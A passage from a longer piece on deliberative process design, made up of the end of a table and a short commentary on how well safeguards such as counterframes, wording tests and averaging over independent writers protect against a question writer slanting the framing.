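| Counterframes | Remove much of it if the frames are equally strong | Remove little if the writer picks weak rivals |
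| A right to rewrite the question and request information | Removes what the deliberators notice | Removes little if the writer controls the rules or the replies |
| Testing the wording on people | Finds large effects | Removes none, and shows the writer what works |
| A first deliberation to choose the question | Dilutes it if the candidate questions are similar | Moves the power to the first panel and whoever selected it |
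| Unanimity across wordings | Usually replaces the verdict with the default | Removes none if the writer likes the default |

The safeguards near the top work well against deliberate slant because they take decisions away from the writer. If she appoints the ten independent writers herself, averaging loses most of that advantage and protects only against accidental slant. A wording test becomes more useful if somebody else runs it and publishes the result for every version, including those the company rejected. A reviewer could then see whether the writer had picked the version that most supported the verdict she favoured.
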